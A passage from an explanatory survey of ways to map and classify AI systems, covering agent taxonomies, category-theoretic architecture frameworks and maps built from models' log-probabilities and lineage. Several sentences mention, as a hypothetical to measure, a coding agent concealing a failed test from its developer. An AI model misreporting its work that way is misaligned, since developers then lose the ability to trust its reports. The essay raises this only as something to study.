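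The third step needs an account of what an unconstrained distribution would look like. Biologists have argued about this since the 1980s, when Pere Alberch tried to infer the rules of development from deformed animals. Two-headed vertebrates are fairly common, but three-headed ones seem never to occur. Alberch reasoned that natural selection could not have produced this pattern, because such animals die without offspring, so the limits must lie in how embryos develop. Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of monsters*, object that selection also acts on embryos, and some forms may die too early for anyone to record them. They also find it unclear what variation would look like without development's influence, since development produces it. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* adds that infinitely many forms do not exist, so a form's absence needs explaining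 only if there was some reason to expect it.

The conclusion also covers very different causes. Solé and colleagues write in their abstract that the voids "are not accidental", yet the first cause they list, evolutionary contingency, is largely historical accident. They say explicitly that the voids in the aneural space do not mark impossible forms. Evolution explored few designs, and laboratories favour familiar materials and timescales. If accident, physics and laboratory habits all count as explanations, almost any void fits the conclusion, and a reader cannot tell from a void whether someone could build a system there.

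Researchers can separate these causes if they have enough data. In *Birds That Don't Exist*, Chia, Swain and colleagues (2026) studied 1,378 species from a large group of songbirds that includes sparrows, finches and tanagers. They reduced ten body measurements to four axes that held 95 per cent of the variation, then searched for holes that persisted as they linked species over increasing distances. One hole, where a medium-sized bird with a fairly thin beak would fit, had apparently stayed empty for seven million years, although the space around it was crowded with species. In ten simulations of random evolution on the same family tree, no hole lasted as long in such a crowded region.

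Chia and colleagues then tested seven explanations for the hole. Other songbirds have the missing form, so it is neither impossible nor useless. Missing data and known extinctions did not explain the hole either. The researchers favour competition, because birds with that form had arrived in South America some 20 to 30 million years ago, well before most of the group's species near the hole, and they tend to defend territories. The evidence for competition is indirect, and newer estimates of the group's age would cut the seven million years to three or four, but competition from these earlier arrivals is still the most likely explanation.

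A similar check is possible for the low agency of artificial systems. Humans combine high agency with high computational complexity, so the combination is possible in at least one kind of material. The remaining explanations are limits specific to machines and the way people choose to build them. The definition of agency explains much of the gap, because engineers normally make software whose continued existence doesn't depend on what it does, though the trading program shows how they could do otherwise.

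Solé and colleagues report that the region of the human–AI space with high cognitive complexity and rich exchange in language stayed largely empty until large language models arrived. The obstacle was the technology of the time, though someone mapping the space in 2010 might have mistaken the gap for a fundamental constraint.

Counting each AI system separately also overstates the evidence, because developers copy one another. A hundred models that share the transformer architecture are more like a hundred closely related species than a hundred independent attempts. Chia and colleagues could allow for ancestry because biologists have a family tree for birds. A comparable study of AI would need a record of which systems borrowed their designs, data or parameters from which others. Axes like Raup's would also help, because researchers could use them to construct the missing systems. In *Widespread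 convergence towards functional optimization in the lower jaws of crocodile-line archosaurs*, for instance, researchers generated jaw outlines across a whole space of shapes. Some outlines were impossible because they crossed themselves. The researchers computed how well the others would work and found that real jaws mostly fell outside the regions with the worst performance.

### Rosenbloom's eight cells

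A taxonomy made of yes-or-no questions doesn't require measuring distance along an axis. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, Rosenbloom (2026) collected 88 contrasts that researchers use to describe techniques in AI and cognitive science, such as rules versus neural networks. He sorted them into groups of 31, 32 and 25 and reduced each group to one core contrast, a procedure he calls *dichotomic analysis*.

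- *Asymmetric or symmetric*: an asymmetric technique runs from input to output, as a feedforward network does, while a symmetric one can fill in any missing part from the rest.
- *Uncontrolled or controlled*: an uncontrolled technique runs automatically, while a controlled one involves deliberate choices, as in slow human reasoning.
- *Metadata or data*: metadata here means numbers about symbols, such as network weights or the utilities of outcomes, while data means the symbols themselves, such as rules and goals.

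Three contrasts give 2³ = 8 cells, and the distance between two techniques is the number of contrasts on which they differ. Feedforward networks (asymmetric, uncontrolled, metadata) and planning (symmetric, controlled, data) differ on all three. The if–then rules of Soar, a long-running program for modelling the mind, are asymmetric, uncontrolled and data, which puts them one step from neural networks and two from planning, although researchers have usually thought of rules and networks as opposites. Rosenbloom's examples fill all eight cells, so no contrast duplicates another.

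A whole system covers several cells. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network, reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves. Rosenbloom assigns it the four controlled cells plus the cell for feedforward networks. He compares it with the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus among researchers about the parts a humanlike mind needs, which covers every cell except the two that are both symmetric and controlled. Both have mechanisms for acting in sequence and learning from reward. AlphaZero also has search but lacks the Common Model's store of general knowledge. Researchers have not yet agreed on how the Common Model should handle search or reflection.

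Rosenbloom infers from this coverage that AlphaZero is stronger in correctness and safety, and the Common Model in certain kinds of real-time efficiency, generality and learning. A predictive taxonomy requires such inferences from position, but these rest on his judgement of which strengths go with each side of each contrast, and he reports no measurements to check them. The placements are also open to some interpretation. He can say that both systems cover the whole asymmetric half only if he counts the nodes of AlphaZero's network as a minimal amount of data. He calls the broader method relatively weak, for use where no stronger one exists. One could test the distances by checking whether improvements to a technique carry over more easily to techniques one step away than to those three steps away.

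### Graded profiles of AI agents

Regulators need to know what an agent can do and who is supervising it more than they need to know about techniques. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, and *efficacy* is the ability to affect the environment. *Goal complexity* covers how well the agent breaks a goal into parts and balances them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out four profiles using these grades.

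| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy grade combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. Complete control of a simulation and slight influence in the physical world both get a 3. The two cases call for quite different safeguards, but a regulator who saw only the grade could not tell them apart.

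The four dimensions can vary separately, as the car's high autonomy and low generality show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest some possible metrics for them, such as the length of the tasks an agent completes compared with the time people need, but they say that choosing and validating metrics remains a significant task. The conclusions they draw from a profile are mostly advice. For example, a highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring, and complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want. This advice is sensible, but it follows almost directly from the definitions.

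### One agent under three taxonomies

A typical coding agent today consists of a language model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, and software that lets it edit files, run tests, search the web and keep notes. It works for hours on a task, and a developer reviews the result before release.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the agent's autonomy is 3, because it does most of the work alone and leaves critical decisions to a person. Its goal complexity is 4. Its generality is at least 3, and arguably 4 if it can also handle most other kinds of mental work. Efficacy is hard to grade if the developer lets the agent change a live website directly. That environment is not simulated, mediated by a person, or physical in their sense of tangible objects, but the consequences may be serious. Removing the review would also raise the autonomy grade without any change to the model, which fits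 their view that a profile belongs to a deployment and needs regular revision.

In Rosenbloom's map, the model itself belongs with feedforward networks. The agent adds asymmetric, controlled cells because it chooses tools step by step and is trained by reward, and its notes and files add data. It is unclear whether the agent also covers the planning cell. It may write a plan, try it, and go back when a test fails, which looks like planning from outside. But the network may only be producing one piece of text after another, whereas AlphaZero has a search procedure that its programmers built in. The map classifies techniques, so careful people could disagree about this cell.

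Solé and colleagues would presumably give the agent high computational complexity and low agency, since nothing it does in an ordinary task determines whether it continues to exist. The agent and the developer form a co-operative hybrid. If the developer came to depend on the agent and stopped checking its work, the pair would move towards dysregulated integration.

The agent thus scores fairly high on autonomy, which concerns supervision, and low on agency, which here concerns survival. The profile would be most useful to someone deciding what permissions to grant, Rosenbloom's cells to someone looking for a missing component, and the hybrid space to someone worried about over-reliance. None of them lets a reader infer whether the agent will honestly report a failed test.

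Taxonomies that place AI systems along chosen dimensions might be more useful if they were tested against evidence. Several people could independently grade fifty deployed agents on the dimensions, to see whether they agree. Researchers could then check whether the grades are related to something not used in grading, such as how often the agents conceal a failed test. The relation would have to hold for new agents, and predict better than knowing only which model each agent runs. Researchers could also drop the chosen dimensions and extract new ones from measurements of many models, though the new dimensions might have no obvious meaning.

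## Architectures described in category theory

A profile of grades leaves out how a system's parts connect. Two coding agents could get the same grades even if one tests its plans against a model of the world and the other has no such model. Category theory, a branch of mathematics about things that combine in sequence, can describe these connections. Some researchers hope to derive a system's properties from that description, instead of judging them case by case as makers of taxonomies do.

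A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f ends at the object where an arrow g begins, the two combine into a single arrow g ∘ f, meaning "first f, then g". Every object has an identity arrow, and combining it with another arrow leaves that other arrow unchanged. When three arrows run in sequence, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair we combine first.

For example, a thermostat could have three objects: a temperature reading, a verdict (cold or warm) and a command to the heater (on or off). The arrow *compare* goes from reading to verdict, and the arrow *switch* goes from verdict to command. Their composite, switch ∘ compare, goes from reading to command. This description specifies which part feeds which, but not the temperature at which the heating comes on.

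A *functor* maps each object and arrow of one category to an object and arrow of another, preserving identities and composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). One functor maps the thermostat's arrows to ordinary functions, with *compare* becoming the rule "cold if below 19 degrees". Another maps them to *stochastic maps*, which give probabilities for the possible outputs instead of a single definite output. Suppose the comparator outputs "cold" in a cold room 90 per cent of the time, and the relay turns the heater on after 80 per cent of "cold" outputs and never after "warm". In a cold room the heater then comes on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Once we have chosen the parts, the composition rule determines this number. The same abstract thermostat can therefore describe many concrete ones, each specified by a functor.

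Most parts of an AI system have several inputs, so researchers draw *wiring diagrams*, in which boxes represent arrows and wires represent objects. The symbol ⊗ stands for wires that run side by side. A box of type S ⊗ Θ → A takes an S and a Θ and outputs an A.

### Wiring, knowledge and constraints

In the 1970s, Michael Arbib and Ernest Manes's "Machines in a Category" applied category theory to automata and other simple machines. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) extends the idea to designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. These designs come from separate research traditions, each with its own mathematics. The paper puts them all into one category, ArchAgents, whose objects are architectures and whose arrows are translations between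 them.

An architecture here is a plan of a whole agent's modules, not only of a neural network's layers. It has three parts:

- a *syntactic layer*, which specifies the types of wire, the boxes and the permitted wiring;
- a *knowledge layer*, which specifies the kinds of knowledge an agent can hold and the operations that can change them;
- a *constraint layer*, which specifies which wires carry which knowledge and the laws that every implementation has to obey.

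De los Riscos and colleagues illustrate the knowledge layer with two doctors. Both observe symptoms, choose a treatment, watch the result and revise, so their wiring is identical. One can split a diagnosis in two or merge many cases into a general rule, while the other keeps a single explanatory model for all illness and can only adjust its numbers. Suppose a new disease appears with the same symptoms as an old one and becomes equally common. If a drug cures 90 per cent of patients with the old disease and 30 per cent of those with the new one, the inflexible doctor's estimate of the cure rate settles at 60 per cent, which is wrong for both groups, whereas the flexible doctor can give the new disease its own diagnosis.

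In the opposite case, two robots revise knowledge in the same way but differ in their wiring. Both travel to a café and correct their estimates by the same rule, but one treats traffic, weather and time of day as a single block. The other makes separate predictions from each and, after arriving late, corrects only the prediction that was wrong.

The distinction between changing numbers and changing structure is less clear than the example of the doctors suggests. A neural network with a fixed architecture changes only its parameters, but it can still learn to distinguish two diseases it used to confuse, as long as something in its input differs between them. Whether it resembles the doctor who changes numbers or the one who changes structure depends on what counts as a unit of knowledge, and whoever writes down the knowledge layer decides that.

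### Reinforcement learning as an architecture

The simplest case study is reinforcement learning. Its wiring has four types: states S, actions A, experiences E and parameters Θ. Three boxes connect them:

- Policy: S ⊗ Θ → A chooses an action;
- Interaction: S ⊗ A → E carries it out and records what happened;
- Update: Θ ⊗ E → Θ revises the parameters.

The knowledge layer holds parameters and experiences, and has one operation, which uses experience to revise the parameters. De los Riscos and colleagues add four constraints. The stored knowledge must estimate future reward. The estimates must converge on values where the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The policy must follow the estimates. What happens next may depend only on the current state and action.

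Without the first of these constraints, the diagram would fit any program that acts and adapts. But the constraints define reinforcement learning more narrowly than ordinary usage does. REINFORCE, a standard method from 1992, would not count because it adjusts a policy directly and stores no estimates of future reward.

The link between wiring and knowledge also has a technical fault. De los Riscos and colleagues define it as a *profunctor*, which assigns a set of links to each pair of types and carries those links along arrows. They build both layers from *hypergraph categories*, in which wires can split, merge, end, or start from nothing. This means there is an arrow from every kind of knowledge to every other kind, so a wire with a link to one kind must have links to all of them. Yet their table for reinforcement learning links parameters only to parameters and experiences only to experiences.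 A plain list of linked types would avoid the conflict. They plan to look for a simpler interface for a different reason, which is that profunctors may be more expressive than they need.

### Agents as interpretations

An *agent* of an architecture is a pair of functors into the same concrete setting, such as sets and functions or stochastic maps. One functor interprets the wiring and the other interprets the knowledge. The pair must satisfy the constraints, and every box that handles knowledge must match an operation in the knowledge layer.

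De los Riscos and colleagues check these conditions for tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the program changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, u) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions u available in s′. If the old value is 10, the reward is 2, the best next value is 20 and γ is 0.9, then the target is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With α = ½, the entry rises from 10 to 15. The program's parameters and its knowledge are the same table, so the two functors match trivially.

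They don't match for a neural network. Suppose a model computes the values of two actions, left and right, as w and 2w, where w is a single weight. With w = 10, the values are 10 and 20. The table rule would raise left to 15 and leave right at 20, but the model can raise left to 15 only by changing w to 15, which also raises right to 30. Real networks have many more weights, but they also share them between situations, which is partly why they generalise. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that neural agents generally fail the strict condition, and they leave a weaker, approximate condition to future work. Without it, the definition excludes most modern reinforcement learning systems.

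### From reinforcement learning to causal reinforcement learning

A program that only tracks associations can draw the wrong conclusion from medical records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who took it may have died at a higher rate than those who didn't, even though the drug helped. *Causal reinforcement learning* adds a model of what causes what, so that an agent can work out what would happen if it gave the drug to a particular patient.

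The diagram replaces the single store Θ with two stores, Θπ for the policy and Θc for the causal model. The policy box takes both stores as input. Each store has its own update box, so there are two feedback loops instead of one. A new box, Do: Θc ⊗ A → Θc, takes the causal model and an action and returns the model as that intervention would change it.

So far, only the labels make this architecture causal. De los Riscos and colleagues list the laws that would distinguish it but do not formalise them. For example, Θc must be a genuine causal model, and Do must represent intervening in the world, not just observing it. Without these laws, the same diagram also fits an agent that has an ordinary predictive model and implements Do by noting which action it is considering.

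### Re-reading an agent under another architecture

A translation F from architecture A to architecture B maps each type and box of A to something in B that can serve the same role. F also lets us convert agents in the opposite direction, from B to A. The converted agent implements each part X of A the way the original agent implements F(X), so I_A(X) = I_B(F(X)). For instance, we could translate reinforcement learning into causal reinforcement learning by mapping Θ to the pair Θπ ⊗ Θc and the update box to the two updates together. This converts a causal agent into an ordinary reinforcement learner whose Θ has two parts.

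However, the re-read agent may break A's constraints. Suppose an architecture called Loop has the same wiring as reinforcement learning but no constraints. The translation from Loop to reinforcement learning re-reads reinforcement learners as Loop agents, which always works because Loop has no constraints. The translation from reinforcement learning to Loop re-reads Loop agents as reinforcement learners. It fails for a program that counts its visits to each state and acts at random, because visit counts are not estimates of reward.

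De los Riscos and colleagues call a translation *admissibility-preserving* if every re-read agent satisfies the constraints. Their main theorem is that agents form a *fibration* over architectures along these translations, though not necessarily along others. We can picture each architecture with its agents stacked above it. In a fibration, for any translation from A to B and any agent above B, there is a best-matching agent above A, and re-reading in two steps agrees with re-reading in one. Anyone who has shown that a translation from A to B preserves admissibility can therefore reuse every agent of B as an agent of A without checking each one.

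The theorem is less informative than it sounds because it does not help determine which translations preserve admissibility. Its proof combines a standard construction with the definition of an admissibility-preserving translation. The difficult part is showing that the constraints still hold after translation between a particular pair of architectures.

### Schemas and AIXI

Corbacho and Arbib have worked since the 1990s on *schema-based learning*, in which an agent's knowledge consists of many reusable units called schemas, each linking some kind of input to some kind of output. De los Riscos and colleagues reach this architecture from causal reinforcement learning in five steps:

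1. Split observations and decisions into components.
2. Allow many models at once, instead of one causal model and one policy.
3. Replace the single learning process with specialised modules.
4. Add a memory, so that modules can learn from past experience at any time.
5. Put a "body" between the environment and the "mind" to turn raw signals into structured observations and decisions into movements.

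The resulting knowledge layer has operations for creating, deleting, combining and refining schemas, which are the kind of operations that the inflexible doctor lacked.

AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent, is wired as a single, simple loop in which a predictor guides each action and the history records the result. Its knowledge layer is richer and contains weighted environments, but these have no wires of their own and affect behaviour only through the predictor.

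| Architecture | What the agent stores | How its knowledge can change | Special constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | One set of parameters | Revise the parameters | Four, formalised |
| Causal reinforcement learning | Policy parameters and a causal model | Revise either one, or intervene on the model | Listed only |
| Schema-based learning | Many schemas and a memory | Create, delete, combine, refine or revise schemas | Left to a companion paper |
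| AIXI | History and weighted hypotheses | Extend the history, reweight the hypotheses | Listed only |

The companion paper, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (de los Riscos and Corbacho, 2026), describes schema-based learning on four levels, from the rules for combining schemas up to the interactions of several agents with an environment. It maps each implemented schema to a probabilistic model.

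### Which properties follow from the diagrams

These descriptions are meant for deriving properties of agents. For example, de los Riscos and colleagues argue that schema-based learning gives some protection against *catastrophic forgetting* because an update changes only the schemas in use. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning a new task destroys what a system had learned about earlier ones.

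The diagram supports part of this argument. While two schemas are on separate wires, revising one doesn't change the other, because the functors keep side-by-side parts separate. But the agent then returns the revised schema to a common store, through a box of type store ⊗ schema → store, and the knowledge layer allows an implementation of this box that overwrites the whole store. A suitable law would require that returning one schema doesn't change what the agent gets when it then fetches a different one. This law would protect the other schemas in every agent of the architecture, whereas at present their protection depends on the implementation.

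None of the four knowledge layers has any equations of its own. When a category has only the standard equations, very little follows from a diagram beyond what its author drew.

De los Riscos and colleagues mark their section on properties as deprecated and promise a revision. The section still uses the notation of an earlier version, in which architectures had different components. Its most useful idea is a *certificate* that an agent has some property. A certificate consists of a theorem proved elsewhere, a mapping from the theorem's terms to the agent's parts, and evidence that the agent meets the theorem's assumptions. For Q-learning, the theorem might be that the values converge if the program keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A certificate would help a reader who can check the evidence but could not have produced the proof, though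 the prediction would still come from the older theorem.

An appendix states 18 results without proofs. Some are ambitious, such as the claim that every architecture embeds in a single universal one. Three of the results restate the Yoneda lemma, the basic fact that in any category an object's relations to other objects determine what it is. The claim that AIXI cannot split into independent modules rests on the assumption that AIXI chooses actions by a globally coupled computation, which is close to the conclusion.

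The first result in the appendix, that a constraint-preserving translation from A to B turns every agent of A into an agent of B, looks wrong as stated. If it held, the translation from reinforcement learning to causal reinforcement learning would turn a plain Q-learner into a causal agent with nothing to supply the causal model. The main text constructs re-readings only from B to A.

De los Riscos and colleagues say openly that they have not yet used the framework to derive non-trivial results. Their work plan has four stages and no dates:

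- In the very short term, they want to prove the results in the appendix, simplify the interface between wiring and knowledge, specify what translations preserve, and work out which properties agents inherit from their architectures.
- In the short term, they want to order properties by which ones imply which, and to add further cases, including hierarchical reinforcement learning.
- In the medium term, they want to describe learning, environments and experiments in the same language, and to relate ArchAgents to other categorical frameworks.
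- In the long term, they want to compare architectures by what their agents can do, find structural principles that general intelligence requires, and run a shared platform for experiments.

The medium-term stage matters most for prediction. The framework does not yet describe environments, so it defines no experiment that could refute a derived property such as resistance to forgetting.

### Categorical deep learning

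Category theory can also describe a neural network's internal structure. *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) presents one theory to connect the constraints that a network should satisfy with the operations that implement the network. It starts from *geometric deep learning*, which derives a network's layers from symmetries of its data. A layer f is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every transformation g.

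A linear layer for a picture with two pixels, x and y, has four weights and produces the outputs ax + by and cx + dy. If swapping the pixels has to swap the outputs, then a = d and b = c, which leaves two free weights. Similarly, if shifting a larger picture has to shift the outputs by the same amount, the layer must be convolutional, meaning that it applies the same pattern of weights at every position.

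Many computations, unlike symmetries, can't be reversed, so Gavranović and colleagues generalise from symmetries to other structures, such as lists. A list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. A function f respects this structure if f(empty) = r₀ and f(item, rest) = r₁(item, f(rest)). If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, f adds up the list, so the list 3, 5 gives 3 + (5 + 0) = 8. If r₁ is a trainable network, f is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same component to each item in turn. To handle training, they use a category called Para, whose arrows are functions with their parameters attached. Sharing weights between two parts of a network then means copying one parameter into both.

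Their evidence is that the theory recovers existing designs. They hope it will also guide new ones, including networks whose reasoning people could verify, but they leave these to later work.

Gavranović and Lessard worked on this at Symbolica, a start-up. *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024) reports that the company raised $2 million and then $30 million more. Its founder, George Morgan, told VentureBeat that its main product would be a description of how to generate architectures, not a single model. In the LessWrong discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, one commenter bet against its commercial success because of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human insight built in. Another replied that the lesson favours learning and search, so it does not count against a structured method that learns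 and makes good use of extra computing power. In *Neural + Symbolic*, Symbolica concedes that it has not solved its central problem, general program synthesis, and presents a tool called Agentica as its first steps.

*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) describes the linear parts of a transformer's attention mechanism as arrows in a version of Para. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) extends the method from symmetries to logical rules, many of which are not reversible. For example, A and "if A then B" together imply B, but B does not imply A. Mahadevan's *Rethinking AI* (2026) proposes categories and functors as a foundation for AI and machine learning as a whole. In July 2026 he gave a tutorial, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers*, at a leading machine-learning conference.

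### Whether the formalism only relabels known facts

A sceptic could say that most of this work gives new names to old knowledge. Textbooks on reinforcement learning already explain that a policy picks actions and that experience changes the policy. Schema-based learning is classed as modular because its definition lists separate schemas. In June 2025, a reader of Baez's post asked which concrete machine-learning problems categories were solving, and Baez answered that category theory is better at solving abstract problems.

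One reply is that precise definitions reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in loose descriptions. They revealed the mismatch between neural networks and the Q-learning table, as well as the faulty interface. This benefit is real but modest, because specialists already knew that changing shared weights to correct one value disturbs others, and the interface problem arose from the framework itself.

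*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a better reply because it contains a new result. The network's task is to draw a closed path on a surface from a written instruction. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, *a* could mean one trip around the ring and *b* one trip around the tube, so *ab* means *a* followed by *b*. Sargsyan sets two requirements for a network that composes properly. The path for a combined instruction must be the paths for its parts joined end to end. Instructions with the same meaning, such as *ab* and *ba* on a torus, must also give paths that one can deform into each other.

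Sargsyan proved that softmax self-attention, the standard mechanism in transformers, cannot meet both requirements exactly, whatever its parameters. Attention mixes information across the parts of an instruction, so its output for one part depends on the other parts and their order. Sargsyan also formalised the proof in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The equations of each space then specified a different network, which generates the path for each part separately and joins the results. In experiments on three spaces, these networks did 2 to 10 times better than the alternatives. One of the spaces was the Klein bottle, where a trip along b reverses the direction of a, so that bab⁻¹ = a⁻¹. A component that learned this relation closed a 46 per cent gap in error on the instructions that involve it, as the theory predicts.

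This is a prediction made from an architecture's description, so the relabelling objection does not apply. It is unclear how far the result extends in practice. The theorem concerns exact composition, but transformers can write long programs that work, so approximate composition is evidently enough for many tasks. The successful networks also had the task's rules built in, and nobody can write down such rules for most of what people ask a language model to do.

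The objection is stronger against ArchAgents, which has few equations to derive anything from. The two doctors would be a good place to start. Researchers could try to prove how large an agent's errors must become when it has a fixed set of hypotheses and meets two diseases it cannot tell apart, then test the theorem on programs that de los Riscos and colleagues never examined.

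## Maps measured from existing models

Researchers can also make a map by measuring many existing models in the same way and placing each model according to its measurements. They don't have to choose the axes in advance, as makers of taxonomies do, or write down laws, as ArchAgents requires, but they do have to decide what to measure. The main options so far are the probabilities a model gives to texts, its parameters, the text it writes and its results on tests.

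### Models as lists of log-probabilities

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.01. Long texts have very small probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

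Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, use these logarithms as coordinates. They fix a set of N texts and compute the log-probability of each text under every model, so that each model becomes a list of N numbers. Then they subtract each list's own average from its entries. The squared distance between two of the resulting lists, divided by 2N, approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models,

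KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. The divergence measures how much longer a compressed file of p's writing becomes, on average, if someone compresses it using q's probabilities. There are far too many possible texts for anyone to compute the sum directly.

Oyama and colleagues prove the approximation with the theory of exponential families, a standard class of probability distributions, but a shorter argument gives the same formula. Let d(x) = log p(x) − log q(x), so that q(x) = p(x)e^(−d(x)). The probabilities in q add up to 1, so the average of e^(−d) over texts drawn from p must be 1. If the models are close, d is small and e^(−d) is roughly 1 − d + d²/2. That can average to 1 only if the average of d is about half the average of d². The average of d is the divergence, by definition. It is also much smaller than typical values of d,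 so the average of d² is almost the same as the variance of d. Therefore

KL(p, q) ≈ ½ Var(d).

If both models are also close to the source of the N texts, those texts can be used in place of texts drawn from p. Subtracting the averages and taking the squared distance is a way of computing the variance.

For example, suppose only three texts exist and all three are equally common.

| Text | Probability in A | Probability in B | A's coordinate | B's coordinate | Difference |
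|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.192 | −0.103 | 0.295 |
| News item | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.096 | 0.051 | −0.147 |
| Poem | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.096 | 0.051 | −0.147 |

The logarithm of 0.40 is −0.916 and A's average log-probability is −1.108, so A's coordinate for the recipe is 0.192. The squared differences add up to 0.130, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives 0.0217. The exact divergence is 0.0226, so the approximation is about 4 per cent too low.

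The real map uses 10,000 texts of about 1,000 bytes each, from a public collection called the Pile, and 1,018 models, most of them with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Processing a model with 7 billion parameters takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Adding a model requires only its own list, so it doesn't have to be run against each of the others.

Models from the same family are mostly close together, and models specialised for programming form a compact region. The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B is apparently a re-uploaded copy of it. The lists have 10,000 entries, but 42 directions account for 90 per cent of the variation between models.

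These distances are less exact than the toy case suggests. The third-nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B has an estimated divergence of 28.8 from it. By the formula, d then has a standard deviation of about 7.6, so the two models' probabilities for the same text typically differ by a factor of around 2,000. That is too large for the derivation to strictly apply, so Oyama and colleagues checked the distances empirically. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, they could compute exact divergences token by token, and these had a correlation of 0.89 with the squared distances. Among 287 models that divide text into the same tokens, the correlation was 0.90, though they had to approximate the true divergence in another way. The distances seem good enough for finding a model's neighbours, but I would not read much into their absolute size.

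The map also depends on the choice of texts, much as the Legg–Hutter ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. Adding more program code to the sample would separate the programming models more finely. Like any distance based on outputs, this one can place models close together even if they work differently inside.

### Predicting benchmark scores from position

Oyama and colleagues used 996 models with published scores on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to fit a formula that predicts a model's score from a weighted sum of its coordinates. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth until every model had a prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is an exact straight-line relationship, ranged from 0.94 for school mathematics to 0.97 for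 science questions, and was 0.98 for the average score across all six benchmarks.

The map predicts benchmark results even though its coordinates contain none. It also helps show what some models were trained on. Some models give the 10,000 texts unusually high probabilities for their benchmark scores, and these are largely the same models whose developers list the Pile as training data. They had probably seen some of the texts during training.

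Oyama and colleagues point out that the correlations may be high because many public models are slightly altered versions of one another. If one version is in the fitting set and another is in the test set, the second one's score is easy to predict, and predicting it is only weak evidence of how the method would handle an unfamiliar model. Judging how much this matters requires knowing which models are related.

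### Atlases and family trees

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording those relations in a graph. Each point is a model, and an arrow runs from one model to another if someone made the second by changing the first one's parameters. The change might be further training (fine-tuning), storing the parameters with less precision (quantization), or combining the model with another (merging). This graph is close to the family tree needed to study empty regions in the space of AI systems, although it omits cases where one model borrows only another's design.

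Most of the graph is missing. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held over 1.5 million models at the time, and more than 60 per cent had no documentation. Horwitz and colleagues therefore infer the arrows from the models' parameters. Unrelated networks can't be compared directly this way because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. But fine-tuning changes parameters only slightly, so descendants keep their ancestor's neuron order and models within a family can be compared.

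The nearest model is not always the parent, so they add rules drawn from over 400,000 documented relationships:

- Parents nearly always appear first. In 99.73 per cent of cases the parent has the earlier upload date.
- Quantized models rarely have children. Only about 0.6 per cent of them do.
- Successive saves from one training run form a chain, while variants trained from a common parent form a fan. In a chain, models close in time are also close in their parameters.

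With these rules, the method correctly identified the parents of 79 per cent of models in a Qwen family, 80 per cent in a Llama family and 85 per cent in a family of image generators. The best alternatives scored 33, 25 and 51 per cent. But the test covers only models with known parents, and undocumented models may follow different patterns.

A model's lineage alone is enough to estimate some of its benchmark scores. In a family of 17,500 models around Mistral 7B, only 300 had labelled scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Horwitz and colleagues estimated a model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest labelled relatives, with distance measured in lineage links. The estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, against 8.5 for a simple baseline, and had a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. The log-likelihood map reached a correlation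 of 0.96 on the same benchmark with a different set of models. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the map's accuracy could come from capturing which models are related.

When a company keeps a model's parameters private, researchers can still compare what it writes. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from population genetics, treating a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They give every model 128 unfinished pieces of mathematics or code, sample 32 continuations of each, and compare the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

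S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

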